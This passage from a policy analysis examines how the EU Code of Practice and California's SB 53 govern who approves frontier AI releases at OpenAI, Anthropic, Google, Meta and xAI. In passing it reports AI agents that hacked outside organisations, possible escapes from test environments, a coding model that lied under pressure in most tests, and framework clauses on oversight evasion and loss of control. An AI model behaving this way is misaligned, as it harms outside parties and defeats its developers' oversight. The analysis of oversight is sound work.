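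A signatory's Safety and Security Framework explains how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe how the company allocates responsibilities and whether, and how, governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed with a model. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it. The glossary defines a document as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, and the Framework must explain how the company determines that an update is confirmed. The AI Office should therefore learn something about how the company approves changes to the Framework, though it may not learn who approves the company's models.

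For each model, the company also writes a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how independent external evaluators influenced the decision. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim version without delay, and that version must include the description of how it decided to proceed.

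The EU has kept a version of the decision-by-decision account that California's legislature cut from SB 53, but only the regulator is sure to see it.

A company could still meet Measure 7.2 with a sentence such as "Senior leadership reviewed the test results and approved the release." But the AI Office, unlike an ordinary reader, can ask who took part in the decision.

Another limitation is that Model Reports cover only models that reach the market. If the risk officer permanently blocks a model, the company never has to write a report on it, so the AI Office receives reports only on approved models. Measure 10.1 partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and to show them to the AI Office on request. But signatories don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it only when asked. By then,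 people may remember a disputed decision differently.

An overruled objection might also show up in the company's assessment of its own Framework, which is required at least once every 12 months after it places a model on the market. The assessment has to list any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them, so it should mention if a chief executive went around the risk committee. But Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access only to the Framework and its updates, so the office may have to request the assessment.

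The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

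If a company publishes a summary of a Model Report, it must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the "safety and security mitigations". The glossary distinguishes these from "governance mitigations", a third category that includes the allocation of responsibilities. A company could therefore meet this requirement without disclosing who approved the model. The Code lists no minimum contents for the summary of a Framework.

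The argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell a regulator more if their competitors can't read it, which is presumably why the AI Office gets documents with so few redactions. But confidentiality also means that fewer people can catch a false or empty account. An employee who remembers that the risk officer objected can check a published document against her memory, but she may never see a confidential Model Report. The frameworks that companies publish in California give outsiders some of this information, but they don't have to include the account of each decision, the most useful part of what the AI Office receives.

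### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported about 26 early signatories. The European Commission lists 21 companies and mentions xAI separately, but warns that some signatures may not appear on its list immediately. The safety and security chapter is relevant to only a few signatories. Its chairs, the independent experts who led the drafting, assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. The transparency and copyright chapters probably matter more for smaller signatories such as Aleph Alpha or Pleias.

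Meta refused to sign the Code, so Commitment 8 doesn't bind it. The commitment applies in full to xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI must show that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties through what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". No Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed. The Act still binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based (scope clause, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

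A company that refuses to sign gives up the legal certainty that signatories have, as The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains. It must then convince the Commission that its own methods satisfy the Act. For governance, this may be easier than following the Code. Article 55 of the Act mainly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't mention dividing responsibilities within the company or separating the risk officer from the head of product. One of the Act's recitals gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of good risk management, but a recital only helps interpret the law and creates no duty of its own. Meta could therefore argue that it complies with the Act without anything resembling the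 grid.

The same gap affects signatories, because the fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the Code. If a signatory ignored Commitment 8, the Commission would probably have to show that this had led the company to breach one of its duties under the Act, such as mitigating systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. One with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum per violation.

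*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can use its other powers, which bear more directly on who decides. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand at least as much access as the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off logs that would record what the Commission does. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. A company facing a possible fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and its business secrets stay confidential.

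The Commission thus has formal authority to stop a release, which no outside body has in California. Whether it can use that authority in practice depends on what it knows and when. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but the Model Report with the test results may not arrive until launch day. The AI Office could block a launch in advance only if it heard about a problem earlier, perhaps in one of its regular dialogues with companies.

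The AI Office also needs enough staff to read what companies submit. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. When the chairs finished the Code's safety and security chapter in July 2025, they called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

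If the chairs were right about the number of providers, 40 people would be about three to eight per provider. That might be enough to read every Model Report closely. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the definition, the AI Office could end up like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

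The first formal information requests give some idea of the AI Office's priorities. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August 2026. On safety, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers of advanced models did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

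*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, the questions to that larger group were about copyright. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reported that the Commission didn't name the recipients and that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that the questionnaires mostly concerned safety and copyright.

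In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, says the AI Office had sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said those requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These topics overlap so much with those of the August requests that she may have been describing the same requests.

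None of these public descriptions mentions who inside a company can approve or stop a model. The closest topic they mention is what companies do with outside safety recommendations. A full answer might reveal who received a recommendation and who rejected it, but a company could also reply that the relevant teams consider all feedback carefully. The questionnaires may have covered more than officials said, since Mätzler reports that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

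The AI Office could use the power summarised on the European Commission's *Article 91* page to ask signatories for the key decisions that they have committed to track under Measure 10.1, including any release that a risk officer opposed. The request would have to specify its legal basis, its purpose and the information required.

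## What OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says about who decides

Since 28 May 2026, OpenAI has used one 20-page document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both California and the EU. The document is OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office as a signatory of the Code.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't name the person who approves a release. It refers readers instead to an appendix of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older document that the company wrote voluntarily.

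### Which document counted, and when

SB 53 took effect almost five months before the Frontier Governance Framework came out. In between, OpenAI's legal framework was probably the Preparedness Framework, last revised on 15 April 2025. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by ignoring a safeguard clause in the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's defence that the group had misread the clause. OpenAI did not point to a different legal framework, which would have ended the argument.

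In its May announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The announcement didn't identify the document that had filled that role since January.

The framework does not appear to have changed since May. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, and none seems to have appeared. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to web pages, detected only formatting edits in September. But it monitors the announcement page, so it could have missed a change to the framework.

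### What section 6 says

Section 6, on responsibility for risk management, is about 130 words long. It opens by saying that OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited maintain governance structures and practices designed to meet legal requirements and "ensure implementation of the processes in this Framework". The quoted wording nearly matches SB 53's item on internal governance. The next sentence says that these practices include managing risks throughout a model's life and carrying out legal and compliance reviews. Both sentences are generic enough to apply to almost any AI company with a legal department.

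OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland provides the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

A regulator can learn from this which company to contact. But OpenAI doesn't say what powers the Irish board has, what reports it receives, or what happens if it objects to a release that the chief executive wants. The Irish company could formally refuse to put a model on the EU market, but a subsidiary's owner can usually replace its directors.

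Under section 2.5, if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has reduced the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for internal use and further development, and may be deployed. That sentence of the framework doesn't name an approver. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

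Section 6 ends by directing readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail about our deployment governance", but it does not otherwise describe how OpenAI approves a release.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Appendix B fits on one page. Together with the body of the Preparedness Framework, it sets out how a decision moves through the company.

The process starts with automated tests of a model's capabilities. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, such as having experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could happen, the protections against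 each, and the risk that remains. It can then recommend release, request more evidence, or say that the safeguards are inadequate and suggest better ones.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives every final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them". These decisions include whether to release a model and whether to accept the remaining risk. The CEO or designee can decide without the advisory group, which can't "filibuster". They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make.

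The board of directors ranks above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports. The board itself may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee's power to act alone is less clear. In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release, but Appendix B, two months later, gives it no such power. Appendix B also refers to the "OpenAI Board of Directors", whereas the Frontier Governance Framework places the committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Readers have to infer that the Foundation's board is the one that can reverse the chief executive's decisions.

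Even so, under Appendix B, the advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule that decision. Unlike the opening of section 6, each of these statements could turn out to be false.

The advisory group may have more real authority than its name suggests. It has the final say on whether the Preparedness Framework covers an ambiguous case. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to disaster and which OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. If the group finds that a model has crossed no threshold, it can recommend no further action, and a busy chief executive has little reason to investigate. But the chief executive, whose launches the group might delay, appoints its members, and the framework asks them to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

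The board's power depends on the information it receives. The blogger thezvi's post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the first version of that framework, under which the advisory group sent its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Under the 2025 version, recommendations go to leadership and the committee can ask for information, so a director now has to suspect a problem before requesting the report that would reveal it. The 2025 change log has an entry called "Clarify the governance process", but it doesn't mention this change.

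### Who can rewrite the rules

In Section 7 of the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists who may propose changes to the document: the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel, and executive leadership. This is the longest list of job titles in the framework, but it covers only the right to propose changes.

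The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. It also supplies the factors for the framework's yearly assessment, such as new regulations, more capable models and incidents elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland.

Section 7.1 is titled "Update and approval process", but it doesn't identify who approves an update. A board has less power when changes are only presented to it than when they need its consent. In an earlier post about its safety practices, OpenAI described plans for an integrated safety framework for model launches that the Safety and Security Committee would approve.

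Putting lawyers in charge makes sense for a document meant to satisfy two laws, but lawyers are also likely to be wary of specific promises that SB 53 would make binding.

Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow a different process. The advisory group reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. So the person with the final say over releases can also rewrite the text that describes that authority, unless the board intervenes.

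### Filling in the Code's grid

The grid below sorts what OpenAI has published by the Code's four responsibilities and five levels. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on the Preparedness Framework, and a dash means neither document names anyone.

| Level | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisory function, or another independent body | Board of OpenAI Ireland, for the EU; Safety and Security Committee* | – | – | – |
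| Executive function | – | Chief executive or designee* | Safety Advisory Group* | – |
| Operational teams | – | Incident response teams | Legal and compliance reviewers | – |
| Internal assurance | – | – | – | – |
| External assurance | – | – | – | Security auditors only |

**Oversight.** Two bodies share this cell. Neither document explains how they divide the work or which would prevail if they disagreed about a model.

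Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk, which comes close to what the EU Code of Practice means by owning it. The Code's suggested arrangement would also make the heads of research and product risk owners, but OpenAI mentions neither. At lower levels, response teams investigate and contain incidents, but no manager owns the risk of a particular model.

**Support and monitoring.** Appendix B describes the advisory group as "overseeing" the framework, but the chief executive appoints the group, so it isn't an independent supervisor and fits better under support and monitoring. OpenAI doesn't list the group's members or their jobs, so readers can't check whether the group is separate from research and product development, as the Code's model arrangement requires.

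A safety testing team would go in the operational row, where the public documents are least helpful. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not previously named the executive to whom this work reports. That fact belongs in the grid, and it became public because OpenAI was contesting a news story. The statement didn't mention the Head of Preparedness, a post listed in section 7.

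**Assurance.** Outside auditors check OpenAI's security controls against standards such as SOC 2. OpenAI says it "may" also consult outside experts about a model or its safeguards. But neither document assigns anyone to tell a board whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The legal and compliance reviews come closest, though OpenAI doesn't say that anyone reports the results to a board.

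A cell that is empty here may be filled in the full Framework that the AI Office sees, which could name an internal auditor and the owner of every model. In California, the same document is the framework itself, and there is no fuller version. SB 53 would require OpenAI to describe any redactions, and the text describes none, so whatever is missing was probably never in it. These gaps don't breach SB 53, because the law doesn't require the grid.

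### The six questions

| Question | Frontier Governance Framework alone | With the Preparedness Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | Not stated | The chief executive or a designee |
| What may they decide? | To approve a model if the remaining risk is acceptable | To release or refuse, and to accept the remaining risk |
| At what trigger? | Capability tiers, with no set response to each | "High" and "Critical" thresholds, each with required safeguards |
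| On what information? | Test results, and advice where available | The advisory group's recommendation and reasons |
| Who can overrule them? | Not stated | The board |
| Is there a record of use? | None published | Internal records of the group's decisions |

The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's definition of a Critical model: one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not include this requirement.

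OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. It doesn't promise to record when the chief executive rejects a recommendation. After the February release, a spokesperson told Nolan that the advisory group had helped confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The statement is evidence that the group took part, but not that it has ever delayed anything.

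Better evidence of someone using the power to stop came in August, when OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say who ordered the pause or whether the advisory group recommended it. But it does describe a rule for alarms during training that is more specific about who stops what, and when, than anything in the Frontier Governance Framework. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are "expected to pause the activity".

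In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticized the frameworks of leading developers, including OpenAI, for sometimes lacking "clear decision authority". That criticism applies to section 6 of OpenAI's framework but largely not to Appendix B.

### Does the law reach Appendix B?

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its frontier AI framework, so it matters whether Appendix B is part of OpenAI's.

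It can reasonably be argued that Appendix B is part of OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI says that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and section 6 refers readers to Appendix B on a subject that SB 53 requires OpenAI to cover. Because OpenAI relies on Appendix B to show how it governs itself, it would find it hard to deny later that the appendix counts. If a court agreed, OpenAI would also have to publish and justify any material change to Appendix B within 30 days.

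The case against looks stronger, because OpenAI calls only the newer document "our Frontier AI Framework" and describes the older one as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Telling readers where to find more detail does not commit OpenAI to following it. OpenAI also does not clearly need Appendix B to comply, because SB 53's item on governance requires so little that the opening of section 6 might satisfy it. On this view, the chief executive could give someone else the final say at any time without having to explain the change to California.

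Even if the Attorney General won the argument, the chief executive could release a model that the advisory group considered unsafe and still comply with Appendix B, which lets leadership reject the group's advice or proceed without it. The procedure also fits SB 53 imperfectly, because the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, while the statute's threshold is more than 50. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so the advisory group has no threshold to apply to harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework.

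The halt on Critical models would have more force, but it isn't in Appendix B, so the cross-reference doesn't clearly include it. If the whole Preparedness Framework was binding until May, the switch to a new document may mean that the law no longer covers OpenAI's firmest commitment.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Some training and evaluation of Astra had continued under stricter controls, while much of the other work stayed paused. If the halt is binding, the Attorney General could ask whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard before continuing that work, and OpenAI could reply that the stricter controls were the standard. If the halt isn't binding, there is no breach of the framework to investigate.

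OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. But the September post still linked to the 2025 version, and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Until OpenAI finishes that framework, some of its most specific rules about stopping a model are in blog posts. SB 53 bans OpenAI from misdescribing its risk management in those posts, but doesn't require it to follow the rules in them.

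## How Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI wrote their required frameworks

Anthropic separated its legal framework from its voluntary one five months before OpenAI did. Its voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated from September 2023. On 19 December 2025 it published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law.

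In its announcement, Anthropic said the FCF covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also describes the tiers Anthropic uses to judge how dangerous a model is, and explains how the company mitigates risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The transparency page that Anthropic (2026) updated in July 2026 also lists harmful manipulation among the FCF's risks, as the EU's Code does. Anthropic says the FCF serves "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The RSP remains a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

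Neither description of the FCF mentions who approves a release. SB 53 requires Anthropic to cover internal governance in the framework in some form, but the company describes its decisions in detail in the RSP.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company makes its main decisions through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report explains what risks Anthropic's models pose and whether the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then review the draft and the criticism. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans.

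Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors, including, over time, a majority of the board. Both bodies receive the report and the internal criticism without having to ask, while OpenAI's safety committee has to request reports.

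The one exception involves the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already create similar risks. Anthropic may use this argument, but if it plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This check is sensible because Anthropic could use the argument to justify releasing a model it considers dangerous. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and could conclude that the argument played only a minor role, in which case the board would not get a vote.

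The policy doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. It is also less clear about individual releases than about Risk Reports, because a new model doesn't automatically get a new report. The officer's duties include approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, but Anthropic doesn't define "relevant".

Even so, an outsider can learn much more from this than from a general promise of good governance. Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which means many people could notice if a decision didn't match the evidence. It also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Only Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can approve changes to the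 Preparedness Framework.

### Why keep two documents?

Anthropic gives two reasons for the separation. First, the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while SB 53's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Second, Anthropic wants the RSP to focus on the measures the company thinks matter most, and not to grow whenever a legislature adds an obligation.

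A company could also have a more self-interested reason. If Anthropic had used the RSP as its framework under SB 53, a late Risk Report or a skipped board vote could have broken the law. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it would also have had to publish a justification for each material change. That would probably have added little work, because Anthropic already publishes new versions by the day they take effect and records what changed.

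In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the Midas Project's criticism of the arrangement. She calls the FCF "significantly thinner" than the RSP and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. She says this creates a "dual-track system" in which the detailed promises aren't legally enforceable and the enforceable ones are vague. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the FCF because, she says, Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

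In its December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP, which dropped the commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic made the change openly and argued that a pause by one developer could leave the least careful developers setting the pace. SB 53 didn't apply to the change because the commitment was in the RSP, which is voluntary.

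In an explanation Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old commitments had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. Still, if crossing a threshold would halt the business, whoever determines whether a model has crossed it has a great deal of real authority, and their colleagues have strong reasons to pressure them. An outsider couldn't tell from the job titles in a framework whether colleagues had done so.

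Separating the documents has some merit. If Anthropic had been allowed only one, it might have published a shorter one. Readers can still find the detail in the RSP, and SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies to the RSP. Anthropic could face legal trouble for misdescribing who approves its models, though probably not for openly changing the procedure.

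### Google names the forum elsewhere

Google seems to have kept a single document. A staff member at GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed this in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and called Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate documents unnecessary. Google first published the framework voluntarily in May 2024. It released version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 and announced it in a note added to a blog post from the previous September (Google DeepMind, 2025).

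The governance section is new in version 3.1. According to the GovAI post, it briefly states that Google allocates responsibilities for assessing and mitigating risk across the organisation and has escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight. The post criticises the section for leaving out who makes each decision, who can stop a release, and how disagreements between teams are escalated and settled.

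A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows Google to skip a full capability assessment before a low-risk deployment, for example to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" considers the remaining risk acceptable. The footnote gives this body power over safety testing but doesn't identify it.

Google is far more specific about triggers. Its "Critical Capability Levels" mark the point at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and version 3.1 adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For a model that could speed up AI research itself, Google must also make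 this judgement before "high-risk" internal use. When weighing misuse risks, Google may consider what similarly capable public models can already do. Google makes all of these judgements itself, and the framework introduces each one with "we assess".

A dispute in February 2026 shows why it matters who "we" refers to in Google's framework. Google released an updated version of its Deep Think model that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google had promised in its framework at the time to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came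 out seven days after the Deep Think update, which the Midas Project took as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework makes it easier for the company to defend skipping a full assessment of an updated model. It now requires one only if the model's capabilities have increased materially and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An outsider can compare benchmark scores, but can't check what an unnamed group inside the company believed.

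Google has named the group that approves releases, but in a document that SB 53 doesn't require. In an AI responsibility report, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", so it evidently didn't consider the forum's name a trade secret. The report also mentions an AGI Futures Council made up of Google's senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The bigger gap is in what Google has disclosed about independence. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute said it was still unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

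### Meta promises reasons

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, so California's requirements for the company are especially useful to outsiders. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, announced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The announcement doesn't mention SB 53, but the framework is most likely the document that the law requires.

Meta's new framework replaces its Frontier AI Framework, which it wrote to meet its Seoul commitments and which aimed to keep catastrophic risks "within tolerable levels". The new version adds a section on loss of control and applies to both open and closed models. Meta says the update "strengthens how we make deployment decisions" and that it deploys models only when they meet the framework's standards. Meta doesn't say in the announcement who decides whether a model has met them. The same question applied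 to the old framework, since someone had to judge which risks were tolerable.

The more promising new feature is the Safety & Preparedness Report, which Meta first published for its model Muse Spark. Meta says these reports will cover its test results, the limits of its evaluations and "the rationale behind our deployment decisions". California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in September 2025, so Meta is volunteering part of what the deleted clause would have required. That clause would also have made companies explain how they reached their decisions. Without that explanation, a report can give test results and reasons for releasing a model but omit internal objections.

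### xAI's three versions

xAI rewrote its framework twice in less than a year, so it shows most clearly what changed under the law. In its voluntary framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) had a section called "Responsibility for Risks". It began by saying that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners" to foster accountability. It didn't name any of these owners, describe their seniority or give them the power to stop anything.

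The August framework did contain two numbers that outsiders could use. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher points out that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own. Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the week Newsom signed SB 53. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%, just under the limit.

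On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) published a version that declares its own compliance with the California statute. Much of the August text survived, including both numerical limits. Most of the additions correspond to items on the statute's list:

- xAI would consider outside standards during annual reviews.
- It would assess benchmark results and mitigations before deployment.
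- It would review risks "like oversight evasion" before extensive internal use of a model.
- It named some of its protections for model weights, such as encryption.
- Risk owners would carry out periodic audits to enforce the framework.

The audits were the only substantial addition on governance, but the people responsible for reducing a risk would also check their own work. The three lines model is meant to prevent this conflict of interest.

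xAI (2026) replaced this version on 30 June. The governance section is now two sentences long. In the first, xAI claims to have "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" and to ensure that it implements the framework. In the second, it says these practices include managing risks across a model's life and carrying out legal and compliance reviews. The risk owners have moved to the section on incidents, still without names, and their audits have disappeared. So has the sentence about reviewing oversight evasion before extensive internal use.

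xAI also removed both numerical limits and now promises to go ahead with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", a rule that closely follows the EU's Code. The wording is stricter than in the December version, in which xAI said it would "balance various factors" and that a model's benefits might outweigh a bad benchmark result. But xAI doesn't say who decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it refers to "risk tiers" without defining any. Anyone could have compared a MASK score of 71.9% with the old limit of 50%, but to show a breach of the new rule, the Attorney General would have to find out what xAI had determined and who had determined it.

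SB 53 gave xAI an incentive to drop its two numerical limits by making them enforceable, but the timing only partly supports that explanation. xAI repeated both in the version it wrote for SB 53 and kept them for six months. The June text also uses so much of the EU's vocabulary that lawyers may have started again from the Code. If removing the limits was a material change, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. The June document doesn't include one, though xAI could have published it separately.

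### The six questions for four companies

The Anthropic column below uses the voluntary RSP, and the Meta column uses the company's announcement of its framework.

| Question | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated |
| What may they decide? | Whether the risk assessment is adequate, and plans that depend on it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether a model meets the framework's standards | Whether to proceed, restrict access or reassess |
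| At what trigger? | A Risk Report every three to six months, and some major releases | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Not stated | Risk tiers that xAI doesn't set out |
| On what information? | A report by staff experts, with internal criticism | Early-warning tests, and a safety case at critical levels | Tests before and after adding safeguards | Evaluations and "all the available evidence" |
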